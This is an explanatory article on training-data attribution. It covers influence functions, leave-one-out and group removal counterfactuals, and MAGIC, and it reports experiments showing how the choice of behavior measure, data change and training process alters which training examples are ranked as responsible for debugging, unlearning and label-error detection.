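# Which counterfactual about training data do debugging, unlearning, compensation and safety each need?

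## What does it mean to ask what a piece of training data did?

Training-data attribution is a branch of machine learning research that estimates how particular training data affected what a trained model does. Engineers use it to trace a wrong answer to a bad example. It also bears on whether a model still carries data that someone asked a company to delete, how much a writer's work was worth to a developer, and where harmful behavior came from. Each of these uses compares the existing model with one that someone could have trained on different data. The website Data Counterfactuals describes the same kind of comparison in data valuation, privacy, data poisoning, machine unlearning and organized withdrawals of data. But the specific comparisons differ, and the correct answer for one can be wrong for another.

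### Why nobody can look the answer up

A model is a formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. To train a model, a developer picks a set of examples, such as documents, and a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts an example badly. For a language model, the loss on a document is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that come next. The training program takes a small batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction of change in the parameters that would raise that example's loss fastest. It adds the gradients, moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and goes on to the next batch.

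Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write out this procedure in a general form. For the simplest training method it reads

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \, \nabla \ell(z_i; \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $\eta_t$ for the step size, $B_t$ for the batch, and $\ell(z_i;\theta_t)$ for the loss on example $z_i$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 in ordinary training, and setting it to 0 leaves the example out.

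Once the training program has added up the gradients of a batch, the total does not show which part came from which example, just as a bank balance does not show the deposits. Each gradient also depends on the current parameters, which depend on every earlier batch, so an early document alters what all later documents contribute, and later documents can reinforce or overwrite what the early one did. Training produces a single list of numbers, with no separate entry for any document. A developer who saved intermediate versions of the model can reconstruct part of the history, but someone who has downloaded only the finished model cannot. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) remark in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that it is unclear how one could "go back in time" to determine contributions when only the final model is available.

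So "what did this document do?" has to turn into a question about a model that does not exist.

### The three choices behind a counterfactual

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change without a given training point. That is a counterfactual: a statement of what the model would have been or done had the training data been different in a stated way. As it stands it is incomplete. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, list three choices that complete it, and they call the three together a specification, $\mathcal{S} = (B, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{T})$:

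- $B$, the behavior measure, is the number that stands for the behavior in question. It could be the loss on a test question, the score of a particular answer, or a rate of harmful replies.
- $\mathcal{P}$ is the change to the data, such as taking out an example or giving it more weight.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the process that turns the changed data into a new model.

Given all three, the influence of example $k$ on the behavior at a test case $q$ is

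$$I_{\mathcal{S}}(q,k) = \mathbb{E}[\Delta B], \qquad \text{with} \quad \Delta B = B(q;\theta') - B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})$$

where $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the model actually trained on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and $\theta'$ is the counterfactual model, the one that $\mathcal{T}$ yields after the change to example $k$. In words: measure the behavior in the altered model, measure it in the real one, subtract, and average. A positive number means that the change raised $B$. If the change is a removal, then a negative number marks an example that supported the behavior, because taking it away made the behavior weaker. The signs are easy to get backwards, and authors do not all use the same convention.

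The average, $\mathbb{E}$, is there because training involves chance. The parameters usually start at random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. If a developer trains one model with a document and one without it, part of the difference between them is due to chance. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore treats each measured output as an expected value plus noise that averages to zero. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), averaging away enough noise to estimate one example's effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ training runs, so halving $\sigma$ takes about four times as many.

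An average describes what a training recipe tends to produce. That is useful to someone choosing data for the next model, but a person with a complaint about a model already in use may care only about that model. Ilyas and Engstrom handle the single-model case by fixing the starting values and the order of the examples, so that only the data vary. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that averages can also miss the effect of some examples, which drastically change the spread of outcomes over training runs without necessarily moving the mean. They propose predicting the whole distribution of outputs.

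The estimand is the quantity that the formula defines. Calculating it exactly usually takes too much computing power, so people use an estimator, a less demanding method that approximates it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes distinguishing the two as a major methodological lesson of recent attribution work. The distinction matters when two methods rank the same documents differently. One may be a poor approximation, or both may accurately approximate different estimands, and better engineering fixes only the first problem. Li and colleagues found that even exact rankings, which have no approximation error, can disagree when the specification changes.

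### Changing the data

The simplest change is to remove one example. The leave-one-out effect is the change in behavior after someone takes out a single example $z_i$ and retrains:

$$B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D} \setminus z_i}) - B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})$$

Leave-one-out retraining is easy to explain to anyone, which the 2022 survey counts as its greatest strength. Its weakness is that scoring every example in a set of $n$ takes $n+1$ training runs, even if one ignores random variation between runs, and few organizations can afford even a single run for the largest models.

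A group removal effect compares the real model with one retrained after a whole set of examples has gone at once. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, define it with a vector $w$ that has a 1 for each example to remove and a 0 for the rest. In the notation used here,

$$B(q;\theta_{\mathbf{1}-w}) - B(q;\theta_{\mathbf{1}})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ gives every example full weight. One might hope to get this by adding up the leave-one-out effects of the members. For related examples that often fails, and the survey reports that the effect of a coherent group is usually larger than the sum of its parts.

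Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, but the weight can also take other values, such as 0.9, 1.001 or 2. A weight of 2 counts the example as though the dataset held a second copy. Very small changes in weight matter here mainly because calculus can deal with them. Koh and Liang also represent an edit by shifting weight from the original example to a corrected version, to estimate what fixing a label would do, as distinct from deleting the example.

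### Getting from changed data to a changed model

The data alone do not determine the new model. Retraining from scratch means starting from fresh initial values and running the whole training procedure on the altered dataset. This matches the ordinary historical reading of the question, in which the document was never there.

The alternative is to start from the trained model and ask how it would respond to the change. Wei and colleagues give a concrete version that needs only the finished model and the training data. They train that model further on all the data and, separately, on all the data except one example, then subtract the results and average over random orderings. They describe the average difference as the model's sensitivity to the example, and reserve "contribution" for what retraining from scratch would measure.

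For some simple models the choice makes no difference. If the loss, plotted against the parameters, forms a single bowl, training ends at the bottom wherever it began. A neural network's loss surface has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters by splitting the gap between leave-one-out retraining and the usual fast estimate of it into five parts. Two were calculation errors. The other three came from starting at the trained model, from a penalty that keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, and from the fact that training had stopped before reaching a low point. Those three accounted for most of the gap, and for most networks the calculation errors were at least ten times smaller. The fast method gave a reasonably accurate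 estimate of a trained model's local response, which readers had mistaken for an estimate of the effect of retraining.

### The influence function

That fast method is the influence function, a formula from statistics that predicts how a trained model would respond to a very small change in one example's weight. Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning. Suppose that $\theta^\star$ minimizes the average training loss, and add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to example $z$. The rate at which the behavior measure changes with $\epsilon$ is

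$$\mathcal{I}_B(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta B(\theta^\star)^\top \; H^{-1} \; \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta^\star)$$

The rightmost factor, $\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta^\star)$, measures how the loss on the example $z$ changes as the parameters change. If the model already predicts $z$ almost perfectly, this gradient is usually close to zero and the example has little influence, even if it had a large effect earlier in training. The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

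The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. In directions where the loss curves sharply, moving the parameters would worsen the predictions on many other examples, and multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks the move. In flat directions, the parameters can shift with little effect on those predictions. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta B(\theta^\star)$, converts the shift in parameters into a shift in behavior. A document can move the parameters a lot and still score zero if it moves them in a direction that $B$ does not depend on.

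Multiplying the result by $\epsilon = -1/n$ predicts the effect of removing an example, since each of the $n$ examples has a weight of $1/n$ in the average.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the last number is $4 - 10 = -6$, so its influence on $\theta$ is $+6$. The formula predicts that removing it will shift $\theta$ by $-6/4 = -1.5$. The true shift is $-2$, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. For groups, the formula adds the members' influences, so it predicts that removing both 3 and 10 will shift $\theta$ by $-1.25$. The true shift is $-2.5$. Both predictions have the right direction but are too small, especially the one for the pair.

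The formula suits neural networks even less well. It assumes a single best $\theta^\star$ and a training run that reached it, and usually neither assumption holds. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original form performs poorly in practice. The usual fix changes the estimand from the retrained model to a nearby model that responds to the extra weight on $z$ but is penalized for changing its other predictions and for moving its parameters far. The formula keeps the same form, with a better-behaved matrix replacing $H$. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this version on language models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They checked their numbers against the local response, and acknowledged that they did not address how well that response matches the training phenomena they ultimately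 wanted to understand.

Ilyas and Engstrom took a different approach with MAGIC, which computes the derivative through the entire training run, step by step, with the random choices held fixed. It still measures the effect of a very small change in an example's weight, but now on the full training process. When they removed random 1% portions of an image classifier's training data, their predictions of the resulting losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. But a random 1% removal takes out both copies of a twice-stated fact only about once in ten thousand draws, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of removing duplicates.

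### Three documents

The specifications differ most clearly when the training set contains duplicates. Suppose a training set has three documents. P and Q are identical copies of a text that states some fact, and R is about something else. Suppose also that a model repeats the fact exactly when its training set contained at least one copy. Let $B$ be 1 if the model repeats the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The model trained on all three documents has $B = 1$.

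| Documents removed | $B$ after retraining from scratch | Change in $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 0 |
| P and Q | 0 | −1 |

Removing either P or Q alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both documents the same score as R, which has nothing to do with the fact. Removing P and Q together removes the fact. All four rows are exact values, not estimates, so a better approximation would not reconcile them.

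Bai and Zhi (2026) prove a general version in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* In their model, the data fall into groups of interchangeable examples, and the learner needs only one member of a group to handle the whole group. If every group has at least two members, the leave-one-out effect of every example is exactly zero. An example's contribution depends on what else is in the training set. Adding P to a set containing only R gives the full benefit of having P's group represented, but adding it to a set that already contains Q gives no benefit.

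These results depend partly on the all-or-nothing rule, so suppose instead that $B$ is the probability that the model repeats the fact, and that it equals $1 - e^{-3s}$, where $s$ is the total weight on the two copies. The probability is 99.8% with both copies, 95.0% with one and zero with none. Leave-one-out now gives P a small score, a drop of 4.7 percentage points. An exact influence function, which extrapolates from the slope at full weight, predicts a drop of 0.7 points for removing P and 1.5 for removing both copies, but the actual drop for removing both is 99.8. Still, P and Q now rank above R, which is an improvement if one only needs a list of documents to look at.

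Real datasets may cause fewer problems than this one. Koh, Ang and colleagues expected influence functions to struggle with clusters in which removing one point changes little but removing all of them changes a lot. They built groups of similar examples, from 0.25% to 25% of the training set, removed each group and retrained. Influence functions mostly underestimated the effects, often badly, but ranked the groups nearly correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. They used logistic regression, which has a convex loss, and also showed that this agreement need not hold in general.

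The third choice, the process, also matters in the example. Suppose the developer trains the existing model further on R alone instead of retraining from scratch. Under the original rule, the model still repeats the fact, because both copies were in its earlier training set. Removing P and Q together now has zero effect.

### Four people with questions about P, Q and R

An engineer has learned that the fact is false and wants the model to stop repeating it. They can remove documents, correct them, or do some of each, and they have no particular interest in P over Q. They need to know which change to the data would bring $B$ from 1 to 0.

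P's author wants P deleted. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and Chandrasekaran, 2019) gives the usual motive for such a request, which is that a model may have memorized the data and an attacker may be able to extract it. The author has a claim over P but not over Q. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes retraining from scratch on the remaining data as the exact way to unlearn, though this often takes too much computation to do for every request. The author may be asking for a model that matches one trained on Q and R, or for a model that no longer states the fact.

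The people who wrote P and Q want to be paid because the developer earns money from answers that contain the fact. The developer would have lost nothing if only one of the two texts had been missing from the training data, but if both had been missing, it would have had no such answers to sell. Working out how much each writer is owed requires a rule for dividing the money, which a list of removal effects does not provide by itself.

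A safety auditor cares less about this fact than about how often the model repeats facts like it, perhaps private details or dangerous instructions. The auditor can't learn much from one prompt and one reply, so the behavior measure has to be a rate over many prompts and many sampled replies. The data responsible may be an entire source of documents that includes P and Q. The auditor may also have access only to the finished model.

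## Do different counterfactuals give different answers about the same model?

Yes, and sometimes the answers are almost unrelated. This is hard to demonstrate on a large model because exact answers would take too much retraining, so Li and colleagues used a model simple enough that they could compute the counterfactuals exactly.

### An experiment with exact answers

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes in ten classes. The classifier adds up weighted pixel values to score each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. A penalty on large weights gave the loss a single minimum, so retraining from scratch and re-optimizing from the trained model would reach the same weights. For each of 1,000 test images, the researchers ranked 1,000 training images by influence, changing one part of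 the specification at a time.

To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of training images, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.4 means that the rankings put 30% of the pairs in opposite orders. Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs.

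| Comparison | Tau, logistic regression | Tau, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Loss and raw score | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One training step and re-optimization | 0.043 | 0.058 |

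The top three rows change only the behavior measure. The soft margin compares the correct class's score with those of all the other classes combined. If $m$ is the soft margin, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so the loss falls whenever the margin rises, and the two must produce the same ranking once their signs are aligned. The hard margin compares the correct class only with its strongest competitor. If the image being classified is a shirt and the strongest competitor is "T-shirt", a training image that makes "coat" slightly more likely will change the loss but not the hard margin. The raw score doesn't take competitors into account, so a training image that raises every class's score equally looks influential even though it changes none of the probabilities.

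A behavior measure can also track something other than the model's answer, such as its uncertainty. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about a test case without them. They calculate the uncertainty from a simplified version of the trained network in which an example's label does not directly enter the score. A mislabeled photograph can therefore get as much credit as a correctly labeled one, which would be a strange result for someone looking for errors.

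Changing the intervention mattered less in the logistic regression. With an extra weight of 0.00001, the ranking agreed with the leave-one-out ranking at a tau of 0.980, and agreement fell steadily as the weight grew, reaching 0.771 at a weight of 0.1. That is perhaps surprisingly high, because if the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, as is usual, a weight of 0.1 is like adding 2,000 copies of one image. But even at the smallest weight, the two sets of scores had the same sign for only 78% of the images. A roughly constant shift in all the scores would change many signs without changing the order much. Anyone who uses the sign to sort examples into helpful and harmful would get a different answer for about one in five.

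In the neural network, removal and upweighting gave unrelated rankings, and their scores had the same sign for only 5% to 11% of the images, compared with about half expected by chance. This is probably because training stopped before the network reached a minimum of its loss. Any further training then changes the test loss in much the same way whichever example is removed or upweighted. The removal scores must have their sign reversed to be compared with the upweighting scores, so this shared change appears as opposite signs.

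### One step or all the way

The lowest number for the logistic regression comes from changing the training process. The one-step response is how the finished model changes if the developer trains it on one example for a single step. The re-optimized response, which the influence function describes, is where the model would settle if that example had slightly more weight and training continued to the new minimum of the loss. For this comparison, Li and colleagues added a small penalty on moving the parameters to the influence function formula.

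Taking a training step on an example can raise a quantity $B$ even though re-optimizing the model with extra weight on that example lowers it. Suppose a model has two parameters and $B$ is their sum. The average training loss has curvature 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and the example's negative gradient is 10 for the first and $-1$ for the second. One training step moves the parameters in proportion to the negative gradient, so $B$ changes by $10 - 1 = 9$ times the step size. Re-optimization divides each component by the curvature, so $B$ changes by $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$ times the extra weight.

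This matters in practice because gradient similarity, one of the attribution methods that needs the least compute, estimates the one-step response. In the logistic regression, it would be a very poor guide to retraining even if computed exactly. The one-step and re-optimized rankings agree more at the top, where they shared 38% of their top 5% of images, compared with about 5% for two unrelated rankings. An engineer who only wants a shortlist to read might therefore not be badly misled. Pairs of rankings that agree more overall don't always agree more at the top. The rankings for the loss and the raw score agree less overall than those for removal and an extra weight of 0.1, but they share more of their top 5% (79% against 59%).

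### Errors in answering one question

Li and colleagues isolated approximation error by holding the specification fixed and comparing the exact response with a prediction from the slope at the starting point. For single training steps, the predicted and exact rankings agreed less as the step size grew from 0.01 to 1 when they measured behavior by the loss or the hard margin. The rankings stayed close for the raw score, which in logistic regression is a linear function of the parameters, so the slope predicts it exactly. For re-optimization, agreement fell as the extra weight rose from 0.00001 to 0.1.

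The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows the same growth. Giving the 10 an extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the mean by $6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, and the influence function predicts $6\epsilon$. The actual and predicted shifts are 0.0594 and 0.06 at $\epsilon = 0.01$, and 3 and 6 at $\epsilon = 1$. The influence function overstates the effects of all four numbers by the same factor, so it still ranks them correctly at $\epsilon = 1$, even though each predicted effect is twice the actual one. A high tau is therefore not evidence that the predicted amounts are right.

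Some approximations introduce little error. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports tests in which the researchers removed sets of examples from a logistic regression, retrained it and compared the real effects with the predictions. Treating the behavior measure as linear made very little difference in those tests.

When two methods share a specification but disagree, at least one of them is inaccurate. To find out which, researchers need to compare them with a reference computed under the same specification. For several years, researchers tested influence functions on neural networks against the wrong reference.

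### The "fragile" influence function

After Koh and Liang's work in 2017, researchers commonly judged influence functions by comparing them with leave-one-out retraining. The match was good for logistic regression and often poor for neural networks, and in 2020 Basu and colleagues concluded that the estimates were fragile. In 2022 Bae and colleagues proposed the local response as a fairer reference, under the name proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters that minimizes

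$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta_{\mathcal{D}}) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathcal{D}}\rVert^2$$

Here $D_i$ is a penalty for changing the trained model's prediction on example $i$. The middle term favors parameters that make the model worse at $z$, the example to be removed. Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ corresponds to removing it. The last term keeps the parameters close to their trained values.

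Bae and colleagues trained five kinds of network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and removed twenty random examples, one at a time. They compared the influence function's predictions of the change in test loss with three references. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | Local response |
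|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only twenty removals, the correlation between two unrelated rankings will differ from zero by more than about 0.45 one time in twenty, so the middle column is hard to interpret. The contrast between the outer columns is much clearer. Bae and colleagues also argued that the local response is sometimes more useful to know. If training stopped early, retraining without an example partly measures the effect of extra training, which obscures the effect of the example itself.

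### MAGIC and the retraining test

That left people who did want to know about retraining without a good method. Ilyas and Engstrom came close to supplying one with MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run. They test it with the linear datamodeling score. They drop a random portion of the training data, retrain, and measure the loss on a test case. They repeat this for many random portions, then calculate the Spearman correlation between the actual and predicted losses. A score of 1 means that the method ranked all the retrained models correctly.

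Besides the 0.96 on an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned on instructions, again with 1% of the data removed. Earlier methods did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Scores fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20%. The comparison with earlier methods is a little unfair because the test concerned one particular model, while one of the two earlier methods estimates the average over training runs and the other, the influence function of Grosse and colleagues, estimates the local response. Some of their low scores may reflect this difference in estimand.

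MAGIC has more trouble with long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step as they traced it backward. This compounded to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative removed the overflow, but the scores then predicted retraining barely better than chance, at 0.17 and 0.22. MAGIC scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on 100-step stretches in a larger model. Gradient similarity scored near zero on the same retraining tests, as expected from its one-step specification.

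Compute is another limit, because each test case needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this by running each pass on a weighted mixture of test cases and estimating the separate scores from several mixtures. They found that the best mixtures for recovering the sizes of the scores differ from the best ones for predicting the order of retrained models, so the choice of approximation also depends on the intended use.

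Within its limits, MAGIC removes most of the approximation error, but the user must still choose the specification. Running it on the loss and then on the raw score gives two accurate lists that may not agree. In further experiments with language models and mislabeled images, Li and colleagues found no behavior measure that was best for every task.

### This model or the average model

Fixing the random choices is itself part of the specification. Let $f$ be the behavior of a model retrained on some altered dataset, with new random choices each time, and $\hat f$ a prediction of it. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts:

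$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f)^2] = (\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first part to zero, but not the variance, which comes from random choices in training rather than from the data. Fixing those choices removes the variance and makes a perfect prediction possible, but only about one training run.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that this variance can hide a strong correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects. They predicted the effects for a small network that estimates the strength of concrete, using a derivative through training much like MAGIC's. The correlation was close to zero when they compared the predictions with single retrained models, but approached 0.9 when they averaged both the predictions and the retrained models over hundreds of runs. They wrote that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Chance may therefore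 explain part of the near-zero correlations with retraining that Bae and colleagues found, although they did reuse the same starting values.

Two measures that rank examples the same way in any single run can also rank them differently when averaged over runs. The probability of a correct answer is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, so loss and probability give the same ranking in any one run. Suppose removing document X always leaves a loss of 1, while removing document Y leaves a loss of 0.1 in half of all runs and 2.1 in the other half. Removing Y does more damage by average loss (1.1 against 1), but removing X does more damage by average probability of a correct answer (37% against 51%).

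The average is one way to summarize many training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked groups of training examples by their effect on the mean output, on its variance, and on the whole distribution. They measured the last effect with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The top tenths of the rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47% on the concrete data and 54% on MNIST. The top tenths by mean and by variance overlapped by 8% and 11%, about what chance would give. A developer who wants training to give the same result every time would therefore remove different data than a developer who wants a better average.

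In principle, a perfect method for single models also gives the average, because one can run it on many models and take the mean. In practice, this could require a great many models. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under different random seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, and the rankings correlated at between −0.01 and 0.09. As a rough guide, if the scores from any two runs correlate at 0.09, each average would have to include about 90 runs for two such averages to correlate at 0.9.

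Broader categories were more stable across those same changes. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts remained overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues removed the worked examples from part of their larger model's training, it solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples shared the test's format, so without them the model may have failed to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.

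## Which counterfactual helps an engineer fix a faulty prediction?

An engineer with a faulty prediction needs to know how a repair would change it. They might delete, correct or reweight some training examples and then train a new model. The counterfactual should therefore use a measure of the fault itself, a change to the data that the engineer can make, and the training process that will produce the next model. For a small classifier, that process is usually retraining from scratch. For a large language model, it is more often repeating the fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adapts an already trained model to a task.

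The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. The engineer uses the scores to decide which examples to read first, then has to train the repaired model anyway, which shows whether the repair worked. A harmless document ranked near the top takes only a minute to read. Ranking a harmful one too low can waste a lot of computing time, because the fault survives retraining and the engineer has to search again.

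A local response that takes little compute can therefore be good enough. In the smooth version of the three-document example, the influence function badly underestimated the effect of removing P, but it still ranked P and Q above R. An engineer who read the top two documents would see that they make the same false claim and would remove both. A program that deletes one document at a time and checks the result would do worse, because under the all-or-nothing rule it would rule out both P and Q. An engineer who suspects duplicates should look for near-copies of each top-ranked example and test the removal of the whole cluster.

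Using influence functions for debugging goes back to Koh and Liang's 2017 paper. Researchers have since used influence scores to find mislabeled examples, and many have kept the paper's defaults of scoring examples one at a time and measuring behavior by the loss. Either default can mislead an engineer trying to fix a prediction.

### The smallest set that flips a prediction

Instead of scoring single examples, one can look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a prediction. For a test case $x_t$ with prediction $\hat y$, this is

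$$S_t = \arg\min_{S \subseteq \mathcal{D}} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat y(x_t;\theta_{\mathcal{D}\setminus S}) \neq \hat y(x_t;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})$$

In the three-document example, the answer is P and Q together, which no list of leave-one-out effects would reveal.

Nobody can retrain on every possible subset of the training data, so Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, use influence functions to estimate a set of examples whose removal would flip a prediction. They estimate how much removing each example would change the predicted probability, sort the examples by that change, and add them to the set until the estimated changes sum to enough to cross the decision threshold. A second version estimates the model without that set, recomputes the influence of each example in it, and searches for a smaller set within it. This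 made the sets 31% to 72% smaller on average.

They tested both versions with logistic regression on five text classification tasks, removing each set and retraining to see whether the prediction flipped. For movie reviews, with word counts as inputs, the second version found a set for 78% of the test reviews, and almost all of these sets flipped the prediction. The sets averaged 151 of the 6,920 training reviews. For student essays, it found sets for only 12% of test cases. For tweets, with inputs from the language model BERT, it found sets for 90% of test cases, but the prediction flipped in only 68% of all test cases, so about a quarter of the sets failed.

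Shrinking the sets also made them less reliable. On tweets represented by word counts, the average set shrank from 345 examples in the first version to 177 in the second, and the share of test predictions flipped fell from 98% to 91%. A search that stops as soon as the predicted probability crosses the threshold leaves no margin for error, so an engineer might do better to remove a few more examples than the search selects.

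The method can also miss sets of duplicates, because it adds up single-example influences. In the smooth three-document example, the influence function predicts that removing both copies will barely change how likely the model is to repeat the fact. The search would run out of documents without reaching 50% and report that no set exists, although removing P and Q works.

A set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction may contain no errors. Yang, Jain and Wallace describe a positive movie review that the model classified as negative. Removing a single training example, another critic's complaint about a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have reversed the prediction. The misclassified review also mentioned sex and drugs. The complaint was correctly labeled negative, so deleting it would fix one prediction by discarding good data. They suggest that people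 could use such cases to contest automated decisions, such as a student's essay grade, but say a person has to judge whether the examples are relevant. They also warn that several sets might each flip the same prediction.

An engineer who finds a wrong label would usually rather correct it than delete the example. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) look for the smallest set of training examples that would flip a prediction if relabeled, again with logistic regression. On training data without added errors, flipping a prediction required relabeling far fewer examples than removing them would have. The averages were 67 relabeled versus 440 removed for loan applications, 139 versus 637 for movie reviews, and 49 versus 412 for hate speech.

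Logistic regression shows why relabeling a training example can affect a prediction more than removing it. If the model gives the example's label a probability of $p$, the example contributes a gradient proportional to $1-p$. Removing the example eliminates that gradient. Relabeling it also adds a gradient proportional to $p$ in the opposite direction, so the total change is proportional to $(1-p)+p=1$. For an example that the model fits with $p = 0.9$, relabeling has ten times the estimated effect of removal.

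Relabeling is also risky, because changing a correct label introduces an error. When Yang, Xu and Yu flipped 30% of the training labels and looked for ways to reverse the resulting mistakes, the relabeling sets were again smaller than the removal sets. For hate speech, the relabeling sets averaged 56 examples with wrong labels and 8 with correct ones. For loans, they averaged 12 with wrong labels and 23 with correct ones, so an engineer who relabeled a whole set without checking it would, on average, have added more errors than they fixed. Retraining confirmed only some of the sets, from about half for essays to 87% for hate speech.

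### Finding wrong labels

More often, an engineer suspects that many labels are wrong and wants to find them. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images after giving 20% of them wrong labels. They kept another 5,000 images with verified labels as a trusted set and ranked the training images by how much each seemed to harm the model's behavior on that set.

They compared gradient similarity, the one-step method, with TracIn and LiSSA. TracIn adds up gradient similarities from versions of the model saved during training, so it can detect an image whose effect came early in training. LiSSA approximates the influence function. They combined each method with three measures of the model's behavior: the loss, the raw score of the correct class, and the hard margin.

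The table gives the AUPRC. A random ranking would score about 0.2 here, and a perfect one would score 1. The last column gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, after Li and colleagues removed the top-ranked 10% of images and retrained the model.

| Method | Behavior measure | AUPRC | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss | 0.401 | +0.6 |
| Gradient similarity | Correct class's score | 0.345 | −0.4 |
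| Gradient similarity | Hard margin | 0.402 | +0.2 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | +1.1 |
| TracIn | Correct class's score | 0.602 | +3.2 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 0.468 | +2.2 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 0.535 | +1.4 |
| LiSSA | Correct class's score | 0.421 | +0.1 |
| LiSSA | Hard margin | 0.587 | +2.2 |
| Random removal | None | 0.198 | −1.7 |

Replacing the loss with the correct class's score moved TracIn from third to first among the methods but made LiSSA worse. This would have been hard to predict from the task alone. TracIn also did better with the correct class's score on three other network designs, while LiSSA did little better than chance on one of them, MobileNetV2, whichever measure was used.

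Accuracy rose even though the best combination missed most of the wrong labels. About 83% of the 4,500 images it removed were mislabeled, which is roughly 3,700 of the 9,000 wrong labels in the training set.

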